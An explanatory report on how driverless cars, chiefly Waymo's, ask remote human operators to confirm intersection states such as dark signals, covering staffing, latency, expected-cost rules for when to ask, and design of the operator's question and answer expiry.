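# Asking a remote person before an automated vehicle crosses an intersection: design, staffing and reliability

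## What remote confirmation is and what the vehicle needs to know

Remote confirmation is a check that some driverless vehicles make before they enter an intersection. The vehicle stops, sends a narrow question, often yes-or-no, to a person in an operations center, and waits for the answer. The person does not steer. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has described its practice in more public detail than its competitors, partly in reply to questions from regulators and a US senator, so most of the evidence concerns its cars.

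### One car at one dark signal

A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel might, for example, approach a San Francisco intersection where a power failure has left the traffic light showing nothing, which is called a dark signal. Dark signals are slightly hard for cameras to detect because a lamp hidden behind a truck or washed out by low sun also looks unlit. In answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) stated that its cars recognize inactive signals confidently "in most contexts" and treat them as four-way stops, so the car in this example stops.

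At many dark signals, the car takes its turn and goes without consulting a person. In some cases (Waymo's own example is a blackout), the software sends a request for a person to verify that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed". That phrase describes the purpose of the request and may not be the wording on the operator's screen. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records an actual prompt from Austin, where a Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and received the wrong answer, "No".

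The request goes to a shared pool of operators, whom Waymo calls agents. Waymo's system matches each request with a free operator certified for that type of task, according to the company's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). Reading the scene and entering a reply take longer than transmission. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip overseas takes roughly half a second. Waymo gives the average for the whole exchange only as "a matter of seconds".

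According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the operator sees live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives around it, and can rewind the available video. Earlier footage may show that the light was working half a minute ago, or that an officer waved the last group of cars through. The three-dimensional picture comes from the car's own perception, so unlike the video, it may leave out a person whom the software failed to recognize.

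The operator's reply is advice, which the software can reject or delay acting on. The software keeps checking the car's surroundings both while it waits for the reply and after it arrives. Waymo's letter describes a video in which an operator suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it, then goes when the road is clear. At the dark signal, the car likewise checks again for cross traffic and pedestrians, then drives itself through. The operator returns to the pool and waits for a request from another vehicle.

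Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests by themselves before an operator has replied. It told the California commission that cars which ask for confirmation at dark signals wait until an operator has dealt with the request. Both can be true, since the first statement covers every kind of request, including checks on whether the cabin is clean. It therefore offers little reassurance about requests at dark signals, which were the ones that mattered in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when answers came slowly and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them.

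### Assistance, driving and confirmation

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can do the whole job of driving on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions such as certain streets or weather. That job includes watching the road and responding to it as well as steering and controlling speed. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, which means that within those conditions the system must also handle its own failures. If it cannot continue the trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without relying on a human to intervene.

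Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle, in response to some event, so that it can continue its trip. The vehicle still does all the driving. Remote driving means doing some or all of that driving from a distance in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system's steering and speed. J3016 avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because people define it inconsistently.

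Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. Its closest tool is for a car stranded in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator could prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Remote confirmation is a narrow form of remote assistance, and J3016 has no separate entry for it. Other forms give the operator more options. A Waymo operator can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path. In confirmation, the vehicle sends a question and stays stopped while the operator picks from a short list of answers. May Mobility, a smaller driverless-vehicle company that also answered Markey, works partly this way. Its operators may approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes outside its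 pre-approved behavior. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, likewise limits its staff to giving information and advice, which a truck follows only if it finds a safe way to do so.

J3016 defines remote assistance as help with a situation that the automated system "cannot manage", but Waymo's cars also send requests in ambiguous situations that they could confidently handle alone, for extra safety. A request is therefore weak evidence that the car was stuck, and counting every request as a software failure would overcount failures. Crediting the operator with every successful crossing would also overstate what the operator added.

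People disagree about whether those who give such answers are in effect drivers. Senator Markey's office, which gathered the companies' replies, says these people provide "approvals" and "clarifications", among other things, but places responsibility for driving on the automated system.

### Who starts the request, and how many people answer

The vehicle initiates remote confirmation. Operators at Waymo do not monitor a car, or a set of cars, for problems. J3016 illustrates the difference by noting that someone who hears a telephone ring was not necessarily monitoring the telephone. The standard applies this to people sitting in partly automated cars, but it also fits a remote operator, who responds when a request arrives. The operator therefore sees each scene without prior context and has a few seconds to work out what kind of place it is. Remote confirmation also cannot catch the mistake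 when a car is wrong about an intersection but has high confidence, because the car does not send a request.

Waymo has too few remote assistance operators to watch every vehicle continuously. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Roughly half of the operators were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in two cities in the Philippines. This ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because the 3,000 vehicles include cars that are parked or charging. The volume of service may be a better guide. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides and 4 million miles a week. If 70 people were on duty around the clock, that comes to about 34 rides and 340 miles for each hour that an operator worked.

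The fleet has grown since. In October 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at 4,000 vehicles and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) added an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and reported service in 15 US cities, up from six in February. The most recent count is 4,488, from two safety recalls in November that appear to cover every car Waymo runs (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

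The newest published staffing figure seems to be from March, when Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) still put the number of operators on duty at about 70. If that number had not changed by November, there would have been one operator on duty for every 64 vehicles, but there is no good reason to assume it stayed the same. Waymo expects staffing to grow more slowly than mileage because its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves, but it has not published the rate.

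### What can be uncertain at an intersection

The intersection state is the set of facts that determine whether a vehicle may enter: what the signals show, whether they work, who is directing traffic, and who has the right of way. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, calls the conditions that can lead a vehicle to request remote assistance "triggers". Perhaps half a dozen triggers matter at an intersection.

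The dark signal has the simplest rule. California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to stop as if STOP signs controlled the intersection in all directions, and then to proceed cautiously when it is safe. The handbook is paraphrasing the rule for out-of-service signals in section 21800(d)(1) of the state's Vehicle Code, which the City of Irvine quotes on its page about power outages. Under the same section, if two vehicles enter from different roads at the same time, the one on the left yields to the one on its right, except that a vehicle on a road that ends at the intersection yields to traffic on the road that continues.

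A flashing signal looks like a dead one between flashes, but different rules apply. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21457*, a driver facing a flashing red light must stop and then follow the rules for a stop sign, while a driver facing a flashing yellow may go on with caution. If the software mistakes a flashing red for a dead signal, the car still correctly stops, but it may then wrongly expect cross traffic to stop too. All drivers must stop at a dead signal, whereas drivers on the cross street of a flashing red may have a flashing yellow and not need to stop. A car that waits for its turn there could pull out in front of one of them.

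A bus may also hide the light, or two signal heads for the same lane may show conflicting signals. The rule is clear in these cases, but the state of the signal is uncertain. An operator with a second camera angle or earlier video may be able to determine it, or may have no better information than the car.

Officers who direct traffic by hand are a harder case because their gestures override the lights. One of the two November recalls concerned Waymo cars that could stop for a police hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. After an officer raises a palm and turns to face the other street, the order to wait still applies, but a single camera frame from that moment shows a person standing in the road with their back turned. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that the car may lose sight of the person directing traffic, or that person may not be a police officer.

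The vehicle may also need help with closed lanes and emergency vehicles. Cones in an unusual pattern can make it unclear which lane is closed, and Waymo uses this as its standard example of a question for an operator. Drivers in California must move to the right for an ambulance with its siren and red light on, so a car waiting at the line can't rely on a green light alone to decide whether to cross.

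### A clear path and a right to go

"Safe to proceed" combines two questions. The physical question is whether the car will hit anything or be hit if it moves now. The question of rules and precedence is whether it is this car's turn and whether any signal, officer or law requires it to stay.

Whether the path is clear and whether the car has the right to go often have different answers. At three in the morning, a car may face a red light at an empty crossing, where the path is clear but the car has no right to go. An officer's raised hand can hold back a car in front of an open road for a reason only the officer knows. In the Austin case, the car had room to drive past the bus and did, but the bus's lights and stop arms required it to stop. The reverse is just as common. A green light gives a car the right to go, but the California DMV tells drivers to stop for anyone still in the intersection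 and to enter only if they can get completely across before the light turns red.

California's rule for dark signals makes legal permission harder to separate from the physical facts, because it allows a driver to go "when it is safe to do so". But permission also depends on precedence. A car that arrives second may have a clear path for the moment while the other driver still has precedence.

The automated system is better placed than the operator to judge whether the road is clear, because it measures the position and speed of nearby objects continuously, including at the moment the car moves off. The operator sees video that is a fraction of a second old, and the operator's answer is older still by the time the car acts on it. At 25 miles per hour, a car on the cross street covers about 180 feet in five seconds, so a road that was empty when the operator looked may no longer be empty when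 the "yes" arrives. Waymo states that its requests to operators are not meant to help with real-time collision avoidance. Facts about who has the right to go usually stay true for longer. A signal that has lost power will probably still be dark in ten seconds, and an officer directing traffic will probably still be there, although whose turn it is can change with every car.

The split is not exact. In an example from J3016, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees from the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. This question is purely about the path, but the person does better than the sensors because the difficulty was recognizing the object, not measuring it.

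A wrong permission lets the vehicle proceed when it should stay stopped, and a wrong refusal holds it when it could safely and lawfully go. If an operator wrongly confirms that the path is clear, the vehicle's own final check has a fair chance of catching the mistake, since there is an obstacle for its sensors to detect. A wrong permission about the right to go is more likely to get through, because the software could not determine whether the vehicle had that right, and an empty road ahead provides no evidence that the operator's answer is wrong.

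## Deciding when the vehicle should ask a person

When the software can't determine with confidence whether to cross an intersection, the car can proceed anyway or send a request to a remote operator and wait. Proceeding may cause a crash or break the law. Waiting delays the passenger and the traffic behind, and the operator may still give the wrong answer. If a designer expresses these risks and delays in the same units, the software can compare the two options and choose the less harmful one.

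### A rule based on expected cost

Let p be the vehicle's estimate of the probability that proceeding now would be wrong, either because the path is not clear or because the vehicle has no right to go. Let C be the average cost of a wrong entry. Most wrong entries probably lead to nothing worse than another driver honking, but a few end in serious injury. If one in 500 caused $5 million of harm and the rest caused none, C would be $10,000. The expected cost of going without asking is pC.

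A car that asks always pays D, the cost of waiting for the answer. Some risk also remains, because the operator permits a share m of the cases in which going is wrong, which adds pmC. The operator also refuses a share f of the safe cases. Each such refusal costs F, perhaps for a detour or a second request, and since safe cases have probability 1 − p, refusals add (1 − p)fF. Asking is cheaper than going when pC exceeds the sum of these costs. With the m term moved to the left, the vehicle should ask when

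p(1 − m)C > D + (1 − p)fF

The left side is the expected harm that the operator prevents, and the right side is the expected price of asking.

The following numbers do not describe any real fleet. Suppose that C = 10,000, m = 0.05, f = 0.02, F = 20 and D = 5. Solving for p gives a threshold of (D + fF) / ((1 − m)C + fF), which is 5.4 / 9,500.4, or about 0.06%. The car should ask if the chance that going is wrong is more than about 1 in 1,760. If D is instead 300, because the operators have a backlog and the car would block other traffic for several minutes, the threshold rises to about 3.2%, or 1 in 32.

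| Change to the first example | Ask when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| D = 50 | 0.5% |
| D = 300 | 3.2% |
| D = 300 and C = 100,000 | 0.3% |
| m = 0.5 | 0.11% |
| f = 0.2 | 0.09% |

The threshold depends mostly on the ratio of D to C, and less on the operator's accuracy. If the operator permits half of the wrong entries instead of a twentieth, the threshold only doubles, but the check then fails to prevent half of the harm. A sensible threshold therefore does not show that the check works well.

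### Why the threshold has to move

If a car estimates p at 1%, going has an expected cost of 100. Asking has an expected cost of a little over 10 on a quiet day, about half from the wait and most of the rest from wrong permissions. In the backlog, that rises to about 305. A threshold fixed at 0.06% would make this car wait through the backlog at three times the cost of going, while one fixed at 3.2% would make it cross on a quiet day at nearly ten times the cost of asking. Any fixed threshold is wrong when waiting times change, so the vehicle needs a current estimate of the wait from the operations center.

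Waymo seems to have learned in the San Francisco blackout that a low threshold for asking can cause problems when many cars ask at once. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the outage, Waymo wrote that it had set up its confirmation protocols "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now refining them for its current scale. It said the approach had worked in smaller outages. That is plausible, because a small fleet seldom has many cars asking at once, so a low threshold causes little delay.

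Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, later said that the usual redundancy had been counterproductive that day, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*. Drutchas concluded that Waymo must identify where and when the car should "trust its opinion and proceed". Under the cost rule, this means a higher threshold when D is high. Waymo does not appear to have published the threshold it used or said whether it varied with the wait.

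D should also include delay to other vehicles in the fleet. If one operator needs 20 seconds per answer and 30 more cars join before the queue clears, a single needless request adds ten minutes of waiting in total. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a similar problem, in which a language model either answers a query or sends it to a queue of human experts. The system should send the query only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of asking. That marginal cost covers the expert's time and the expected future cost of making the queue longer, so the threshold depends on the current backlog. When the queue is full, the system cannot ask. In the paper's experiments, a method that ignored the queue did much worse once queries arrived faster than experts could answer them. The experts in the paper never make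 mistakes, so m and f are both zero, which is too optimistic for a busy operations center.

A car can also keep gathering evidence while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes software agents that share one busy human. The best policy is for an agent to search for the answer alone and ask only after a certain number of attempts have failed. While the human is unavailable, the agent should keep searching as long as the chance of success, multiplied by the loss that success would avoid, exceeds the loss from making another attempt. At a dark signal, searching could mean watching the cross traffic. If drivers on both roads stop and take turns, the light is probably out, and the car may no longer need an answer.

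The probability p can also change during an outage. It can fall at a dark signal if the car has information that the neighborhood has lost power, because the unlit lamp is then probably dead. Waymo has since given its cars this kind of information. But a large outage also brings police officers into intersections to direct traffic, and p may be higher than usual there. If a company raises one threshold for the whole fleet, its cars will also ask less often about officers' gestures. Separate thresholds for dark signals and for people directing traffic would avoid this.

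### The reject option and learning to defer

The cost rule comes from the reject option in pattern recognition, which lets a classifier decline to answer. C. K. Chow introduced the idea in 1957 and developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derives the optimal rule for declining and the relation between how often a system declines and how often it errs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple form of the rule for two classes. Declining carries a fixed penalty c, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The classifier answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and declines in between. With c = 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

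If the operator never errs, the cost rule reduces to asking when p exceeds D/C, which is Chow's rule with a constant penalty for declining. Chow's version also has an upper threshold, which the cost rule lacks. The cost rule compares only going with asking, so applied literally it would make the car send a request at every ordinary red light, where p is close to 1 and the car should just wait. A request makes sense only when the car is neither sure enough to go nor sure that it must stay.

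Research on learning to defer adds to Chow's rule a model of the person who handles the declined case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier together with a second function, the rejector, that decides whether the classifier or an expert should answer. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The expert may have information the classifier lacks, such as what an operator has learned from just answering ten requests from the same neighborhood.

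A driverless car should decide whether to ask an operator by comparing expected costs, not accuracy alone. In the first example, a car with p at 0.1% is right to go 99.9% of the time, while the operator is right only about 98% of the time. But going has an expected cost of 10, and asking has an expected cost of about 6. Asking is better even though the operator makes more mistakes, because most of those mistakes are refusals with a cost of 20, while each of the car's mistakes has a cost of 10,000. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows for unequal costs like these.

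Operators' error rates also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. In this report's terms, f rose from 17% to 28%. The paper's system estimates an expert's current reliability from recent answers, and outperformed standard methods in tests with simulated experts. It can learn only from answers that someone later verifies, and a fleet operator would have to arrange this verification.

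In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car requested outside help only if resolving its uncertainty was likely to improve its planned path. Compared with asking at fixed intervals, this halved the number of unnecessary requests and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%. The helper was a large AI model in the cloud, but the same principle applies to asking a person. For example, a car that is fifth in line at a dark signal gains nothing by asking, because it can't move whatever the operator answers.

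Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot to predict how well it would do alone and how much a remote operator would help. It explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts than a robot that used fixed triggers, such as moving less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds. It also helped novice operators without slowing experts. Similarly, a car should avoid asking questions that the operator cannot answer either. If a bus hides the signal from every camera, the car would do better to wait until the bus moves.

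### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that among all the scenes where the software puts p at 1%, going is wrong about one time in a hundred. If the software's figures are ten times too low, a scene with a true risk of 0.5% appears as 0.05%, just under the threshold, and the car goes. The expected cost of going is then 50, compared with about 8 for asking.

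*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and that separate thresholds for different classes do better. A system only has to determine whether the risk is above or below the threshold, so it does not need an exact probability in every scene. But with a threshold of 0.06%, the software has to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 3,000, and few systems encounter enough comparable cases to test that. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. If each crossing had carried a risk of 0.06%, about four would have gone wrong, too few to show whether the estimate was off by a factor of two.

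One way to correct a model's probabilities is conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to choose the cut-off. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For example, a robot may be told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. It scores each possible action and keeps those above the cut-off. If more than one is left, it asks a person for help. The designer chooses a success rate in advance, and the method guarantees it, provided that new scenes resemble the examples and the person who helps is always right.

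Calibrating a poor model can cause many false alarms. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, showed two AI models images of planned paths in a driving simulator and asked whether each path was safe. Before calibration, one model flagged 4.6% of the paths that led to a collision and the other flagged 39.1%. Calibration with a target of 90% raised both figures to about 89%, but it also raised false alarms on safe paths from under 2% to 52% and 45%. Calibration moved the cut-off without making the models much better at telling safe paths from dangerous ones. A fleet that used such a monitor to decide when to ask would send a request at about half of its safe crossings.

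### Scenes in which the car never asks

Surveys such as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguish two reasons for a system to decline to answer. The first is ambiguity, where the training data covered this kind of scene but the evidence could support either answer, as when low sun makes it hard to tell whether a lamp is lit. The second is novelty, where the system has had little or no training data of this kind. Software often handles ambiguity reasonably well because it gives intermediate probabilities. In a novel scene it may be confidently wrong, with p close to zero, and the car then doesn't ask a person.

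Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considers this the first safety problem of remote assistance. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) argues that many robotaxi incidents happened because the car did not detect that it should ask for help. For example, cars from two companies drove into freshly poured concrete because the construction markings were too unlike their training data. In another case, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and sent a crash alert to the company's operations center. The car had misjudged the type of crash and began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian underneath.

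Lowering the threshold does little for such cases. If the software estimates p at 0.001%, cutting the threshold from 0.06% to 0.03% produces no request from that scene, but many more from ambiguous ones. The car needs a separate test of whether the scene resembles its training data, or fixed triggers that send a request whatever p is. One such trigger could be a person standing in the middle of an intersection and facing traffic. However, fixed triggers cover only situations that someone thought of beforehand.

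### How often to ask

The main argument for asking often is that a wrong entry is far worse than a short wait. At normal response times, a request can be worthwhile even if more than 99.9% of such requests prove unnecessary. Asking often also makes sense early on, before anyone knows how far to trust the software's probabilities. Saketos and colleagues point out that their system gets feedback on its judgments only when it asks. If it becomes overconfident about one kind of case, it stops asking and gets no evidence that would correct it. Their method therefore assumes the worst plausible accuracy at first and asks less as evidence builds up. This supports Waymo's decision to begin cautiously. It is a weaker reason to keep asking, because reviewers can later check a sample of unaided crossings on recorded video without making any car wait.

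Koopman also warns that if managers count requests and press for fewer, engineers can meet the target by letting cars proceed when they should have asked a person.

However, frequent requests cause the most trouble when many vehicles need help at once. Koopman also notes that more conservative logic for asking creates larger surges in requests, which a company must have the staff to handle, and that dozens of waiting robotaxis could block emergency vehicles. A power failure puts many cars in the same uncertain situation at the same time, so a company cannot judge the burden from an average day. Unnecessary requests may also make the answers worse. Jiang and colleagues cite alert fatigue as a known result of excessive requests, and an operator for whom "yes" is almost always the right answer may become less careful about the rare case that calls for "no". That would raise m, so each request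 would prevent less harm.

On balance, the case for asking often is strong when answers take seconds but weakens quickly once they take minutes. In much of the dispute, the two sides are also discussing different situations. Koopman's examples are mostly of cars that were confident but wrong, while Waymo is trying to cut requests from cars that were unsure but would have been right. A company can cut those requests while adding requests in the situations Koopman describes. Requests per mile do not show whether the company has done so, because the rate falls when the software improves, when the company raises the threshold for asking, and when the cars are overconfident. An outside reviewer would also need to know how many of the unaided crossings were wrong.

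## Framing the question and limiting what the answer permits

Once a car has stopped to ask, the result depends on what the operator's screen shows and what the car may do with the reply. Companies do not seem to have published tests of how they word these questions, so the support for each design choice comes mostly from reasoning about the two kinds of wrong answer and their consequences.

### The wording of the question

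If Waymo's phrase "safe and appropriate to proceed" were used as a prompt, the remote person would have to judge the traffic light, any officer's directions, whose turn it is and the approaching traffic all at once. A narrower prompt might be "Is the traffic light facing the car unlit?" A reviewer can later check the answer against the video. The narrower question also leaves the software to judge gaps in traffic.

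An operator can answer a narrow question correctly and still send the car into a mistake. For example, the operator may correctly report that the signal is unlit while a nearby officer is holding up a palm to stop traffic. One remedy is to ask both what the signal shows and whether anyone is directing traffic. If an answer normally takes 20 seconds and the second question adds three, the same staff can handle about 13% fewer requests. That reduction is manageable on an ordinary day. It is harder to manage in a blackout, but that is also when officers are most likely to be in the intersection.

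Each question should cover only one fact. The Austin prompt asked whether the object was a school bus with active signals, so a "No" could mean either that it was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

Another problem with yes-or-no buttons is that the answer that lets the car move changes with the question. It is "yes" to "Is it safe to go?" but "no" to "Is anyone directing traffic?", and an operator who has pressed "yes" for the last thirty cars may press it again out of habit. Buttons that name the facts, such as "unlit", "flashing red", "flashing yellow" and "working", avoid this. They also let the operator correct the premise of the question. If the question is whether the light is unlit and it is flashing red, "no" gives the car little new information, whereas "flashing red" identifies the rule that applies. Choosing among more buttons takes slightly longer.

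The operator should reply with a fact, not an order. If the operator reports that the signal is unlit, the software can apply the four-way-stop rule itself and wait for its turn. A reply of "go" omits what the operator established, so the software cannot determine which later changes would make the reply invalid.

### The default and the "cannot tell" button

If the operator presses nothing, the car should stay where it is, at least until another procedure takes over. In the cost example used earlier, a wrong entry costs 10,000 on average and a wrong refusal costs 20, so letting the car go by default would be worthwhile only if that were the right choice more than 99.8% of the time. For the same reason, the screen should not open with a permissive answer already selected.

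A designer could also make the operator confirm every permissive answer with a second click. This would catch some slips of the hand but not misreadings of the scene, and people who confirm hundreds of times a shift soon do it without looking. If the extra click takes a second, it also takes up about 5% of a 20-second answer. It should probably be reserved for rare and serious cases, such as an answer that is unlikely according to the car's software.

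The argument for a "cannot tell" button is stronger. Let q be the operator's own estimate of the chance that going would be wrong. With C as the cost of a wrong entry and F as the cost of a wrong refusal, permission has an expected cost of qC and refusal has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. Permission is cheaper only if

q < F / (C + F) = 20 / 10,020, or about 0.2%

An operator who is 99% sure that the light is dead should therefore refuse. Few people would do that, because people asked a plain question of fact tend to give the answer that is probably true. The car then receives the same "yes" whether the operator is 99.9% sure or 80% sure.

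Suppose that "cannot tell" sends the request to a second operator, who settles it correctly, and that this adds a loss of 10. The first operator should then permit if q is below 0.1%, refuse if q is above 50%, and press "cannot tell" in between. This is the classifier's reject option applied to a person. Nobody can distinguish 0.1% from 0.3% by introspection, so the instruction has to use ordinary words, such as "choose 'unlit' only if you can see the whole lamp and have watched it stay off".

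Operators might overuse the "cannot tell" button to avoid blame, which would lengthen the queue and raise the cost of a second operator's answer above 10. A company can limit this by asking operators for a reason. "View blocked" means the car should creep forward or wait for the bus to move, since a second operator looking at the same video would not help. "I can see it but don't know the rule" means somebody better trained should take the request. If the company records these reasons, it also learns which intersections its cameras capture poorly. But if "cannot tell" has the same result as "no", operators have little reason to use it.

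### What the operator sees

For a question about the intersection state, the screen should show the live video first, because the three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives repeats the software's mistakes. The picture is more useful for orientation, since an operator who has just switched from a car in another city needs to know which of six visible signal heads applies to the car's lane. Marking that signal head on the video would also show this, but the operator might then look only at the mark.

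The remote person needs a stretch of video to establish some facts. Two or three seconds of replay are enough to tell a flashing red light from a dead one. Half a minute may show whether drivers on the cross street are taking turns or have a green light.

If a replay of recent video fills the screen for eight seconds, the operator's knowledge of the scene may be eight seconds old when they send their answer. Showing the replay beside the live view reduces this problem. The screen should also display the age of the newest live frame, because a frozen feed of an empty street looks the same as a live one.

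Sound may help remote operators notice sirens and police whistles. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, apparently provides its operators with some audio, since its reply to the Senate inquiry referred to their "visual or audio information".

### Whether to show the car's own guess

The software usually has a best guess when it sends the operator a question, for example that the traffic light is 97% likely to be out. Displaying the guess saves time and may help the operator notice what the software has misread. It also makes the operator more likely to agree, and agreement prompted by the guess is a weaker check on the software.

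In the same cost example, suppose an operator who does not see the guess permits 5% of wrong entries, one who sees it permits 20%, and displaying it saves two seconds, worth 1 in total. If going would be wrong in 1% of requests, the extra wrong permissions cost an average of 0.01 × 0.15 × 10,000 = 15 per request, far more than the time saved. If going would be wrong in only 0.1% of requests, they cost 1.5, and showing and hiding the guess are nearly equal. The 15-point difference is invented, and a company would have to measure the real one by hiding the guess from a random share of operators.

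A compromise is to collect the operator's answer first, then reveal the vehicle's guess if the two disagree. This keeps the first answer independent and lets the operator check both for mistakes when they differ. The method is impossible where the operator's task is to approve a maneuver the vehicle proposes, as at May Mobility, because the proposal reveals the guess.

### How an answer goes stale

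The operator's video reaches them a moment late, and their answer takes another moment to reach the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Senate inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists what the companies disclosed about this delay, called latency. The last column adds how far a car on the cross street travels at 30 mph (13.4 meters a second) during a typical round trip.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Distance in a round trip |
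|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 2.7–3.8 m |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | no figure | 4.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | no figure | 5.4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | no figure | 5.1 m |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | no figure | 6.7 m |
| Zoox | no figure | 333 ms | – |
| Aurora, Tesla | no figure | no figure | – |

Waymo gives its figures as medians, so half of its messages take longer, and nothing in the table shows how much longer.

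The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these delays as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher abroad than at home. But a remote driver steers continuously using delayed video, whereas a car that asks for confirmation is standing still. The office also says no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

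For remote confirmation, the operator's thinking time matters far more than network delay. During a half-second round trip to a center abroad, a crossing car at 30 mph covers about 6.7 meters. While an operator thinks for ten seconds, it covers about 134 meters, so it may have been out of view around a bend when the operator first looked. Moving the work from the Philippines to Arizona would save 0.2 seconds per round trip, or 2.7 meters of the car's travel, while a clearer prompt that saved one second of thought would save 13.4 meters. Waymo compares the speed of its connection to the blink of an eye, which is fair for the network, but network delay is only a small part of how old the operator's information is when the car acts on the answer.

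The age of an answer is the time since the operator last looked at the thing in question. If an operator checks the cross street once and then studies the lamp for ten seconds, the answer about the cross street is ten seconds old, even though the answer about the lamp is fresh. Time in the queue does not make the answer older, as long as the operator sees live video after opening the request and not a picture saved when the car sent it.

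### Setting an expiry time

An old answer is still useful if the fact is unlikely to have changed. Suppose that the operator has truthfully reported a fact that lets the car go. Let r be the chance per second that this fact changes so that going becomes wrong, and let v be the share of such changes that the car would notice for itself. If the answer is s seconds older than a fresh one would be, the chance that it has become wrong without the car noticing is roughly r(1 − v)s for small values. Acting on it adds an expected cost of r(1 − v)sC, while a new answer costs D, the cost of waiting. The car should therefore discard the answer when

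s > D / (r(1 − v)C)

With D = 5 and C = 10,000 as before, if power returns to a dark signal after an hour on average and the car would notice the lamp come back on 99% of the time, the answer remains good for about 180 seconds. If an officer changes gestures every 30 seconds on average and the car would notice 99% of those changes, the answer remains good for 1.5 seconds. If the car noticed none of the changes, the limits would fall to 1.8 seconds for the signal and 15 milliseconds for the officer, which is too short for any network in the table to deliver an answer.

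A time limit on permission can work when traffic signals are dark, but it is not enough when an officer is directing traffic. Permission based on a gesture should last only while the car can see the same person making the same gesture. If a truck hides the officer, the permission should end immediately.

During a backlog, D rises and the formula gives longer limits. At D = 300, an answer about an officer would last 90 seconds. A designer should also set a fixed maximum, because v is hard to measure and the limit is very sensitive to it. If the share of changes noticed falls from 99% to 90%, the limit falls to a tenth.

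The car also needs to measure the age of the video on which an answer is based. It can stamp each frame with the time on its own clock, and the operator's console can return the stamp of the newest relevant frame on the screen when the operator answered. The car then subtracts that stamp from the current time. Measuring from the answer's arrival would leave out the operator's thinking time and the transmission delay.

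### The check before moving

Even a fresh answer should open the way to a further check and not directly to movement. Before it enters, the car should confirm the following:

1. The answer belongs to the current request, at this intersection and for this movement. Permission to go straight does not cover a left turn, and a "yes" for the car ahead does not cover the car behind it.
2. The answer has not expired.
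3. Nothing the car can detect contradicts the answer. The lamp still looks unlit, or the officer is still waving.
4. It is this car's turn.
5. The path will stay clear for the whole crossing.

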